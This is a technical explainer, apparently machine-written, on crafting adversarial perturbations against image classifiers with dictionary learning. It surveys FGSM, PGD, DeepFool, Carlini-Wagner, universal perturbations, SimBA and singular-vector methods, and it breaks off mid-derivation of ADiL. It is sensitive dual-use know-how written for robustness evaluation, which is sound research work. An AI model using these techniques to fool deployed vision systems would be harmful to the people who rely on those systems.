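# Dictionary learning for crafting adversarial perturbations against image classifiers

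## Adversarial perturbations and sparse coding

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues first reported such perturbations in neural networks. Researchers now use them to measure robustness, since a classifier is less robust if a smaller change can flip its label. Most attacks use the classifier's derivatives to compute the change to each pixel.

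Dictionary learning comes from signal processing, where it represents many signals as weighted sums of a few shared patterns. To craft adversarial perturbations this way, an attacker stores a modest number of patterns, called atoms, as the columns of a matrix $D$, the dictionary. For each image, the attacker picks a list of weights $v$, called the code, and adds the weighted sum $Dv$ to the image.

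Few researchers have used dictionary learning to craft adversarial perturbations, and much of the direct literature comes from one group at INSA Rouen. In *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021) compared their dictionary attack with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and universal perturbations. These attacks date from 2014 to 2017, so outperforming them doesn't show how the dictionary attack compares with newer ones.

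### The classifier and the attacker

An image is a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), each between 0 and 1. A classifier $f$ computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are the logits $Z(x)_k$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{Z_k} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is $H = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's parameters. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to $x' = x + e$, where $e$ is small, changes the predicted class, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

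In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as a cheap version of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The usual score for an untargeted attack is its fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changes. (An image that the classifier already had wrong still counts, if its label moves.)

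Attackers also differ in their access to the classifier. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, and so can compute derivatives, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. A black-box attacker can train a substitute classifier, attack that, and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the real target.

### Four ways to measure a small change

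The literature measures the size of a perturbation with four norms:

- $L_0$ is the number of changed pixels, however large each change is.
- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}$, which stays low when many pixels change a little.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

A toy case shows how much the choice matters. Take a four-pixel image $x = (0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.5,\ 0.9)$ and a linear classifier with two classes. Let the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its rival, be $m(x) = -2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4 - 1.12$. For this image it equals 0.18, and the label flips once it drops below zero. Each of these three perturbations brings it to exactly zero:

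| Change to the four pixels | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.030, 0.030, −0.030, −0.030) | 4 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| (0.036, 0.018, −0.018, −0.036) | 4 | 0.108 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| (0.090, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The even change is the smallest in $L_\infty$, the change proportional to the margin's gradient is the smallest in $L_2$, and the single-pixel change is the smallest in both $L_0$ and $L_1$. Saying that one attack needs a smaller perturbation than another is therefore meaningless unless the norm is specified. A perturbation budget, the largest size that the tester allows, also needs a specified norm. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three norms they use ($L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$) perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

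### The five baseline attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$e = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(f(x), y)\big)$$

On the toy classifier, the sign step gives the even change shown in the table. They argue that such a crude step works because its effect adds up across many dimensions. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $a$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon a n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the $L_\infty$ size stays at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the full pixel range, the method drove a shallow classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9% error, though people can still read the digits.

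Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and returns to the budget after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x H(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest one allowed. For an $L_\infty$ budget, that just means clipping each pixel's change to $\pm\varepsilon$. On a linear classifier PGD gains nothing over FGSM, because the gradient is the same everywhere; on a network it usually does. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images and found final losses that clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better within the same budget. It is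 a conjecture with good experimental support on two small datasets, and nobody should read it as a proof.

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss. DeepFool turns the problem around and looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that flips the label. For a linear two-class classifier Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, have an exact answer:

$$e = -\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m\|_2^2}\,\nabla m$$

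DeepFool, in the second row of the table, replaces each of the network's class scores with a linear approximation at the current image and finds the rival class whose boundary is then nearest. It steps to that boundary and repeats until the label changes, and it enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to move the image past the boundary. On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's own $L_2$ norm, against 3.5% for FGSM. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because FGSM had to use one $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and the comparison used $L_2$, which FGSM does not minimise.

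Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack is slower and more thorough. For a target class $t$ it solves

$$\min_w\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attack aims for. The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. They chose a margin over cross-entropy after testing seven objectives on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen targets, attacks using either objective succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed an average $L_2$ change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin. The test took a lot of computation, with 20 values of $c$ per attack and 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

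All four of these are specific attacks, which compute a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for one fixed vector $u$ that fools the classifier on most images:

$$\|u\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_x\big(\hat k(x+u) \neq \hat k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat k(x)$ is the predicted label, $\xi$ the budget and $1-\delta$ the attacker's target fooling rate. The algorithm goes through a set of training images, and whenever the current $u$ fails to fool the classifier on one of them, it adds to $u$ the DeepFool step that would push that image over the boundary, then projects $u$ back into the budget. After several passes over 10,000 images, the resulting vectors fooled six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. The budget was 10 in $L_\infty$ on the 0–255 pixel scale, about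 4% of a typical image's $L_\infty$ norm. Attacking a new image then only requires adding $u$ to it, without computing any gradients.

Later work has made $u$ easier to compute. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports an optimisation method that learns it 13 times faster. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes another method that uses singular vectors of a network's internal derivatives and needs few images.

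### Dictionary learning in signal processing

Classical dictionary learning has nothing to do with fooling anyone. It starts from a collection of signals $x_1, \dots, x_n$, typically small image patches, and looks for atoms that rebuild all of them from a few pieces each. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, state the standard problem, here with $v_i$ for the code of signal $i$:

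$$\min_{D,\,v_1,\dots,v_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\tfrac12\|x_i - Dv_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\|v_i\|_1\Big) \quad \text{with}\quad \|d_j\|_2 \le 1 \text{ for every atom } d_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The $L_1$ penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, which makes the code sparse, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. Without the limit on the atoms' length, the optimiser could make the penalty negligible by using huge atoms and tiny weights. Typical sizes are 100 pixels per patch, 200 atoms and 100,000 patches, with perhaps ten atoms in use for any one patch.

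Solving for $D$ and the codes together is hard because the joint problem is not convex, and a solver may settle in a poor local minimum. The problem is convex in either one when the other is fixed, so most algorithms alternate between the two. The solution is also not unique, since reordering the atoms, or flipping the sign of an atom and its weights, gives an equally good one. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) notes that learned atoms tend to be strongly correlated, so a signal's code may not be unique even with a fixed dictionary. These ambiguities call for caution in interpreting a single atom or weight.

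Three standard tools from this field turn up again in the adversarial work.

Soft-thresholding, $\mathrm{Soft}_\lambda(b) = \mathrm{sign}(b)\max(|b|-\lambda, 0)$, shrinks each weight $b$ towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets it to zero if $|b| \le \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the weights 0.08, −0.05 and 0.01 become 0.06, −0.03 and 0. When the atoms are orthonormal (of unit length and at right angles to each other), applying soft-thresholding once to $D^\top x$ solves the $L_1$ problem exactly.

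Orthogonal matching pursuit handles the stricter problem of using at most $k$ atoms, which is NP-hard to solve exactly. It picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the signal, refits the weights of all atoms picked so far, and repeats until it has $k$ atoms or the error is small enough.

*Exact Sparse Orthogonal Dictionary Learning* (2021) describes K-SVD as a method that learns the dictionary by alternating between sparse coding and dictionary updates. K-SVD limits the number of non-zero weights directly instead of using the $L_1$ penalty in the formula above. It updates the atoms one at a time with a singular value decomposition, which is the "SVD" in its name.

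An attacker has no existing perturbations to reconstruct, so Frecon and colleagues replace the reconstruction error with a term that rewards wrong labels, while keeping the penalty and the limit on the atoms.

### A sparse code is not a sparse perturbation

Give the four-pixel image a dictionary of two atoms:

$$D = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The code $v = (0.08,\ 0)$ uses only the first atom. It gives the perturbation $Dv = (0.04,\ 0.04,\ -0.04,\ -0.04)$, which changes every pixel even though one of the code's two entries is zero. The perturbed image is $x' = (0.24,\ 0.64,\ 0.46,\ 0.86)$. The margin falls from 0.18 to −0.06, and the label flips.

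When both atoms are used, with $v = (0.08,\ 0.08)$, the two patterns cancel on the middle pixels and $Dv = (0.08,\ 0,\ 0,\ -0.08)$. The label flips again (the margin is −0.14), but this time the code has no zeros and the perturbation has two. Sparsity in the code and sparsity in the pixels are therefore separate properties, and in this example the sparser code gives the denser perturbation. The atoms are also not interchangeable, because a weight of 0.08 on the second atom alone leaves the margin at 0.10 and the label unchanged.

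In the title of an attack paper, "sparse" can mean that the perturbation changes few pixels or that it has a sparse code. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) uses the first meaning. It minimises the $L_1$ norm of the perturbation because minimising the $L_0$ norm is NP-hard, and it makes large changes to very few pixels. Such changes are often easy to see, and they run into the limits of the pixel range. When Modas and colleagues adapted DeepFool to $L_1$, it fooled an ImageNet network on nearly all images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but clipping the results to valid pixel values cut the fooling rate to 13%. A perturbation with a sparse code is usually a faint pattern over the whole image, much like the output of an $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ attack, because the $L_1$ penalty on its code doesn't directly limit how many pixels it changes.

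### Between one perturbation for all and one for each

Frecon and colleagues use one dictionary for all images and a separate code for each image, with far fewer atoms than training images. Universal and specific attacks are the two extremes of this scheme. A dictionary with a single atom whose weight is the same for every image is a universal perturbation. A dictionary with one atom per pixel can produce any perturbation, so choosing its code is equivalent to running a specific attack. Between these extremes, Frecon and colleagues tried dictionaries of 2 to 100 atoms on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Once such a dictionary has been learned, the attacker has at most 100 numbers to choose for a new image. Choosing them well still takes some optimisation, which a universal perturbation does not need.

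When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network to resist their universal perturbations, they in effect already used a one-atom dictionary with a code per image. They kept each perturbation's direction fixed but scaled it separately for every image, using the smallest factor that fooled the classifier. They also found that reshuffling the training images produced quite different universal perturbations for the same network, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1 between any two. A classifier can evidently have several weak directions shared across images, so a dictionary could use more than one atom.

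In some of their PGD experiments, however, Mądry and colleagues compared the many perturbations that restarts had found around a single image and saw angles close to 90° between them. They took this as a sign that a low-dimensional subspace does not capture the full variety of attacks. They are probably right, which means a small dictionary will miss most of the perturbations that work on a given image. But an attacker needs only one per image, so a dictionary's usefulness depends on whether its few atoms can produce at least one working perturbation for most images, and on how much larger that perturbation has to be than one found by an attack tailored to that image.

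## Choosing a dictionary

An evaluator can use a ready-made dictionary, compute one from the classifier's derivatives, or learn one by attacking the classifier. A ready-made dictionary requires neither images nor access to the classifier, but finding a small perturbation for nearly every image may take hundreds or thousands of atoms. Fitting the dictionary to the classifier is meant to make far fewer atoms sufficient.

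### Fixed bases and SimBA

The simplest dictionary is the identity matrix, which has one atom for each pixel value. Image compression offers a smoother alternative, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes a $d \times d$ image as a weighted sum of $d^2$ cosine waves. At pixel $(i_1, i_2)$, the atom with frequencies $j_1$ and $j_2$ has the value

$$N_{j_1}N_{j_2}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(i_1+\tfrac12\big)j_1\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(i_2+\tfrac12\big)j_2\Big]$$

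where $N_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j = \sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $j$. Low frequencies give broad, smooth patterns. The two atoms of the earlier four-pixel example are cosine atoms if the pixels form a 2×2 square: one brightens the top row and darkens the bottom, and the other does the same with the left and right columns.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposes SimBA, an attack that works with any orthonormal dictionary. SimBA draws atoms at random without replacement. It adds each atom to the image with weight $\varepsilon$ and queries the classifier. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries weight $-\varepsilon$, and if that fails too, it discards the atom. On the four-pixel image with $\varepsilon = 0.08$, drawing the left-right atom first would lower the margin without flipping the label, and adding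 the top-bottom atom would then flip it.

SimBA's code therefore contains only the values $-\varepsilon$, 0 and $\varepsilon$. Because the atoms are orthonormal, a code with $k$ nonzero entries produces a perturbation whose $L_2$ norm is exactly $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$, before any clipping to the pixel range.

Guo and colleagues compared pixel and cosine atoms on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network. Adding or subtracting an atom lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency cosine atoms they sampled, compared with 73% for pixels. In untargeted attacks, cosine atoms needed 1,283 queries on average and an $L_2$ norm of 3.06, compared with 1,665 queries and 3.98 for pixels. With their step of 0.2, those norms correspond to roughly 230 cosine atoms or 400 pixel atoms per image. Success rates were close, at 97.8% for cosine atoms and 98.6% for pixels.

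These figures may not carry over to other set-ups. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports a re-run of the cosine version on ImageNet that reached only 86.9% success and needed 2,112 queries on average. The advantage over pixels also disappeared in Guo and colleagues' tests on the small images of CIFAR-10, where cosine atoms needed slightly more queries than pixels (353 against 322).

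Restricting the dictionary to low frequencies can also rule out the perturbation that an image needs. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the cosine version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured this limit more directly by running the Carlini-Wagner attack inside cosine subspaces of decreasing size:

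| Number of atoms | Success rate | Mean squared change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

Using 2,352 atoms instead of all of them, a 64-fold reduction, makes the perturbation only about 1.6 times as long in $L_2$. But 147 atoms are too few for almost half the images, even when the attacker has full gradients.

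Random directions are a weaker choice. Guo, Frank and Weinberger also added random noise of a fixed length to images, without any optimisation. Noise from the 2,352-atom subspace fooled the classifier most often, and noise drawn from all directions did so least often. Random atoms also take more memory, because each has 150,528 entries at ImageNet size and making a new one orthogonal to the earlier ones requires keeping them all. The formula above can generate any cosine atom on demand.

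*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) uses another fixed basis, wavelet packets, which split an image into frequency bands, in an attack modelled on SimBA. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adapts the choice of frequencies to the image. Its attack draws the starting direction from noise that is stronger in the bands where the clean image varies more.

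### Singular vectors of the classifier's derivatives

With white-box access, an evaluator can ask which directions disturb the classifier most. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, answer this for a hidden layer rather than for the final scores. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's output and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. For a small perturbation $e$,

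$$h(x+e) - h(x) \approx J(x)\,e$$

so a perturbation that makes $J(x)e$ large disturbs the layer, and they expect the disturbance to grow through the later layers until the label changes. To find one $e$ for many images, they stack the images' Jacobians into a tall matrix $J$ and solve

$$\max_e\ \|Je\|_q \quad\text{with}\quad \|e\|_p = 1$$

The solution is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector. When $p = q = 2$, it is the ordinary leading right singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used $p = \infty$, to match an $L_\infty$ budget, and $q = 10$.

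For one layer of the VGG-19 network and 64 images, storing such a matrix would take about 30 terabytes. They avoid this with a power method, which only needs products of $J$ and $J^\top$ with a vector. With $p = \infty$, each iteration is

$$e \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\big(J^\top \psi_q(Je)\big), \qquad \psi_q(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1}$$

with $\psi_q$ applied to each entry. The sign makes every non-zero entry ±1, and multiplying the result by 10 gives the perturbation on the 0–255 pixel scale. FGSM is the special case with one image and the loss in place of the hidden layer. (Their paper gives $p = 1$ for this case, but the sign step solves the problem for $p = \infty$.)

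One perturbation computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images. It came from the best of the four layers listed for this network, and the other three gave 33% to 52%. The best results on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were 52% and 44%. A perturbation computed from only 16 images still fooled VGG-19 on 56%. The estimated running time is about a minute on one GPU of the period for 32 images and 30 iterations. The best patterns look like dense networks of edges, and early layers, which tend to detect edges, gave better perturbations than late ones.

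*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adds a limit on the number of changed pixels. After each multiplication by $J^\top$, its truncated power iteration keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The iteration starts with a larger $k$ and lowers it gradually, because it converges poorly if $k$ is small from the start. The resulting perturbation consists of scattered, strong dots. On a vision transformer, these dots form a nearly regular grid along the boundaries between the patches that the network processes.

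Using 256 images and changing 5% of the pixels, this attack fooled ResNet-152 on 94.8% of test images, compared with 35.9% for the dense singular vector. However, the comparison is unequal because the sparse attack could change a pixel by up to 1, the full range, while the dense one was limited to 10/255. Changing about 2,500 entries by 1 gives an $L_2$ norm of 50, compared with 15 for a dense perturbation at its limit. Both attacks were much less effective on EfficientNet-B3, with fooling rates of 15.2% and 13.5%. The search for the best layers and settings on nine networks took 765 GPU hours.

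### Why many images share a singular vector

*Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) computes a universal direction without using the hidden layers. The method runs any given attack on a small set of images, scales each perturbation to unit length, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. The universal direction is the right singular vector of $M$ with the largest singular value.

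Suppose that attacks on four images with four pixels each gave these unit-length perturbations:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 & -0.1 & -0.7\\ 0.1 & 0.7 & -0.7 & -0.1\\ 0.7 & 0.1 & -0.7 & -0.1\\ -0.1 & -0.7 & 0.1 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right singular vector is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\|Mv\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared inner products between $v$ and the rows. Here it is $v = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$, the top-bottom cosine atom again. Its inner products with the rows are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, whose squares sum to 2.56. Using any one row as the shared direction gives only 1.90, because each row mixes $v$, which all four rows share, with a pattern found in only one or two images.

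If the decision boundary near an image is flat and perpendicular to that image's own perturbation, an inner product of 0.8 means that a step along $v$ must be $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as long as that perturbation to reach the boundary. The fourth image has a negative inner product, so adding $v$ moves it away from its boundary, while the first three move towards theirs. A universal perturbation would therefore fool the classifier on the fourth image only by chance. An attacker who treats $v$ as an atom and chooses its weight separately for each image can give the fourth a negative weight.

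Kamath and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\lambda$ be the average squared inner product between $v$ and the unit-length perturbations, which is 0.64 in the example. For any $\delta$ below $\sqrt\lambda$, at least a share

$$\frac{\lambda - \delta^2}{1-\delta^2}$$

of the images have a perturbation whose inner product with $v$ is at least $\delta$ in absolute value. If the boundaries are as simple as the proof assumes, a step of $1/\delta$ times the longest specific perturbation then fools the classifier on every such image that the original attack could fool. The sign may differ from image to image, so the theorem fits a one-atom dictionary better than a truly universal perturbation. It is also loose. With $\delta = 0.4$ it guarantees 57% of the images in the example, when in fact all four qualify.

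A small sample is enough to estimate $v$. A second theorem shows that the number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels, provided that the leading direction stands out clearly from the next one and a few directions dominate the rest. In practice, 64 ImageNet images worked as well as 1,024.

The measured fooling rates were modest. At the largest tabulated budget, 14.2% of the images' average $L_2$ norm, the singular vector of 64 gradients fooled VGG-19 on 38% of images and ResNet-50 on 28%. The universal perturbation algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, given the same 64 images, reached 31% and 28%. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets is stronger. Their budget percentages should be read with caution, because they give an average image norm of 450 for pixels between 0 and 1. The norm of a 224×224 colour image on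 that scale cannot exceed 388, so the norms probably refer to pixels after the network's own rescaling.

### Principal components with a free magnitude

Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, fix the direction and let the magnitude and sign vary from image to image, which makes their attack a dictionary attack with a single atom. They stack the gradients of the loss without scaling them to unit length, so images with steep losses count for more, and take the top principal component. An iterative version avoids building the matrix. For a batch of $B$ images with gradients $g_i$, it updates

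$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} (v^\top g_i)\,g_i$$

with step size $\eta$, and scales $v$ back to unit length whenever it grows longer.

They show that the same first-order approximation leads to the average gradient instead when applied to a universal perturbation. In the four-pixel matrix, the average row points the same way as the third row, because the fourth image's opposite sign cancels part of the common pattern. The average row's inner product with the fourth row is only −0.28. The principal component avoids this cancellation because it uses squared inner products.

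With a budget of 10% of the average $L_2$ norm, their direction fooled ResNet-50 on 94.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 56.3% for a gradient-based universal perturbation. Most of the gain came from the direction itself, which still reached 92.2% with the same magnitude and sign for every image. At a budget this large, a step either way along $v$ probably pushes most images over some decision boundary. Kamath and colleagues report only 28% for a closely related method on a ResNet-50. Differences in pixel scale and training images make the two results hard to compare, so a tester should measure the fooling rate afresh rather than rely on either figure.

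Both papers extend their theory from one direction to the span of several, which would give a dictionary with orthogonal atoms. There is some evidence that such a subspace matters to ordinary attacks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) takes adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and removes the part of each perturbation that lies in a low-rank basis. Most of the examples then stop fooling the classifier. Perturbations built from the basis alone also fool the classifier, which is stronger evidence because a perturbation that barely crosses the boundary can fail after losing almost any part.

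### One atom per target label

Atoms can also stand for labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, attack classifiers that assign several labels to one image, such as "person", "road" and "vehicle". An attacker may want to flip any subset of these labels while leaving the others alone. With $C$ labels there are $2^C$ subsets, far too many to train a universal perturbation for each. They learn one atom $u_i$ per label and attack a set of labels $\Omega$ with the sum

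$$u_\Omega = \sum_{i\in\Omega} u_i$$

clipped to an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The code depends only on the labels under attack, with a weight of 1 for each target and 0 for the rest, so a new image needs no optimisation.

Training atoms separately and adding them up works poorly for flipping several labels at once. On OpenImages, a large photograph collection, separately trained atoms flipped a single target label in 97.6% of images, but the success rate fell to 29.6% for two labels, 0.4% for five and zero for ten. Fitting the weights of the sum to each target set raised the two-label rate to 49.4% but still failed for ten. Mahmood and Elhamifar scanned combinations of two separately trained atoms and found no sizeable region where both labels flipped, so better weights could not have solved the problem.

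They train each atom in combination with the others. For label $k$, the algorithm adds a random mixture of the other atoms to $u_k$ and then adjusts the atoms to raise the loss on label $k$. A penalty discourages changes to labels whose atoms are not in the mixture, and a constraint keeps all atoms orthogonal. With this training, the success rate stayed at 95.2% even for 20 labels at once, close to the 96.8% achieved by training a separate perturbation for each set of labels. The computation required grows linearly with the number of labels.

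These results don't carry over directly to ordinary single-label classifiers, where an untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores highest. Still, the failure of the separately trained atoms suggests that existing universal perturbations that work alone may not work when combined in a dictionary.

### Comparing the options

The last row of the table below is the learned dictionary of Frecon and colleagues.

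| Dictionary | Access needed to build it | Images needed | Computing cost | Atoms | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | None | None | None | Orthogonal | Isolated coloured dots |
| Random directions | None | None | Memory for every atom | Nearly orthogonal | Static |
| Low-frequency cosines | None | None | Negligible | Orthogonal | Smooth waves |
| Jacobian singular vectors (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | Hidden-layer derivatives | 64, or even 16 | About a minute on one GPU | One per layer, may overlap | Edge-like texture |
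| Sparse singular vectors (Kuvshinova and colleagues) | Hidden-layer derivatives | 256, plus 5,000 for tuning | 765 GPU hours for the full search | One per run, may overlap | Scattered strong dots |
| Singular vectors of stacked attacks (Kamath and colleagues) | Whatever the specific attack needs | 64 | One attack per image and one decomposition | Orthogonal | A few concentrated regions, or spread out if built from FGSM |
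| Principal components of gradients (Choi and Farnia) | Gradients of the loss | A training set | One gradient per image and pass | Orthogonal | Regular, localised noise |
| One atom per label (Mahmood and Elhamifar) | Gradients of the loss | A labelled training set | Grows linearly with the number of labels | Orthogonal by constraint | A different pattern for each label |
| Learned atoms (Frecon and colleagues) | Gradients of the loss | A training set | Repeated optimisation of atoms and codes | May overlap | Depends on the classifier |

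Orthogonality is mostly a convenience for controlling the size of the perturbation. With orthonormal atoms, $\|Dv\|_2 = \|v\|_2$, so an $L_2$ budget on the perturbation is the same budget on the code $v$. Atoms that are not orthogonal can reinforce or cancel each other, so the attacker has to compute $Dv$ to know its size. However, they can match the directions in which the classifier is weak, even when those directions are not orthogonal.

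A fixed basis is the better choice when the evaluator can only query the classifier. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a black-box attack, still samples its noise from low-frequency cosines, using 9,408 of the 150,528 cosine atoms of an ImageNet image. One version of *QEBA* (2020) also uses low-frequency cosines, while another derives its subspace from gradients. A fixed basis doesn't go out of date when someone retrains the network, and it suits comparisons of several classifiers, because atoms fitted to one classifier would give the attack an advantage against that classifier.

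The case for cosines is weaker on small images, where SimBA gained nothing from them, and under an $L_\infty$ budget. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that taking the sign of a low-frequency pattern creates high frequencies, so an attack that uses sign steps leaves the low-frequency subspace, while an $L_2$ attack stays inside it.

Fitting the dictionary to the classifier makes more sense when the tester has white-box access and can use only about a hundred atoms, given how often 147 cosine atoms failed. The tester should still run the same attack with an equal number of cosine atoms as a control, since a high fooling rate alone doesn't show that learning the dictionary helped.

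## Learning the atoms by attacking a classifier

Frecon and colleagues learn a dictionary by running a targeted attack on all the training images at once and adjusting the atoms along with the codes. They called the method SCADA (Sparse Coding of ADversarial Attacks) in their April 2021 paper and had renamed it ADiL (Adversarial Dictionary Learning) by June 2021.

### The objective

Each of the $N$ training images $x_i$ gets a target label $t_i$, which must differ from the classifier's current prediction. ADiL looks for $M$ atoms and $N$ codes that solve

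$$\min_{D,\,v_1,\dots,v_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^N \Big(\lambda_1\|v_i\|_1 + \lambda_2\|Dv_i\|_2^2 + H\big(f(x_i+Dv_i),\,t_i\big)\Big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|d_m\|_2 \le 1 \text{ for every atom } d_m$$

Lowering the cross-entropy $H$ raises the probability of the target label. The $\lambda_2$ penalty keeps the perturbation small in $L_2$, and the $\lambda_1$ penalty keeps the code sparse.

Nothing in the objective forces a label to flip. If the penalties cost more than the cross-entropy gains, the optimiser leaves the image alone. For a code that is still all zeros, an atom comes into use only if

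$$|d_m^\top \nabla_x H| > \lambda_1$$

that is, if adding a little of the atom changes the cross-entropy at a rate greater than $\lambda_1$.

As in classical dictionary learning, the limit on the atoms' length stops the optimiser from making the $\lambda_1$ penalty small by using huge atoms and tiny weights. Since no atom is longer than 1, the triangle inequality also gives $\|Dv\|_2 \le \|v\|_1$, so the weights alone bound the perturbation's size.

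Frecon and colleagues target the class with the second-highest predicted probability. Finding it requires one forward pass per image, and it is usually easy to reach, though not always the easiest. Suppose the predicted class leads the second class by 0.5 and the third by 0.8, and the gradients of these margins have lengths 1 and 4. To first order, the boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.2 away in $L_2$, so the third class is closer, and DeepFool would choose it. Carlini and Wagner's approach of trying every wrong class would also find it, but with more computation.

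### Why the usual alternation fails

Classical solvers can alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary because each subproblem is a convex regression, as *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017) points out. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) notes that this alternation generally performs well. The dictionary update is usually the easier of the two. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), updating an atom takes one Euclidean projection.

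ADiL could use the same approach with a linear classifier, because the scores would be linear in the codes for a fixed dictionary and in the dictionary for fixed codes, and the cross-entropy is convex in the scores. This argument doesn't hold for a neural network because its scores are not linear in the image.

Take a single image, a single atom and two classes, and suppose that at weight $v$ the predicted class leads the target by

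$$z(v) = 1 + \max(v, 0) - 3\max(v-1,\ 0)$$

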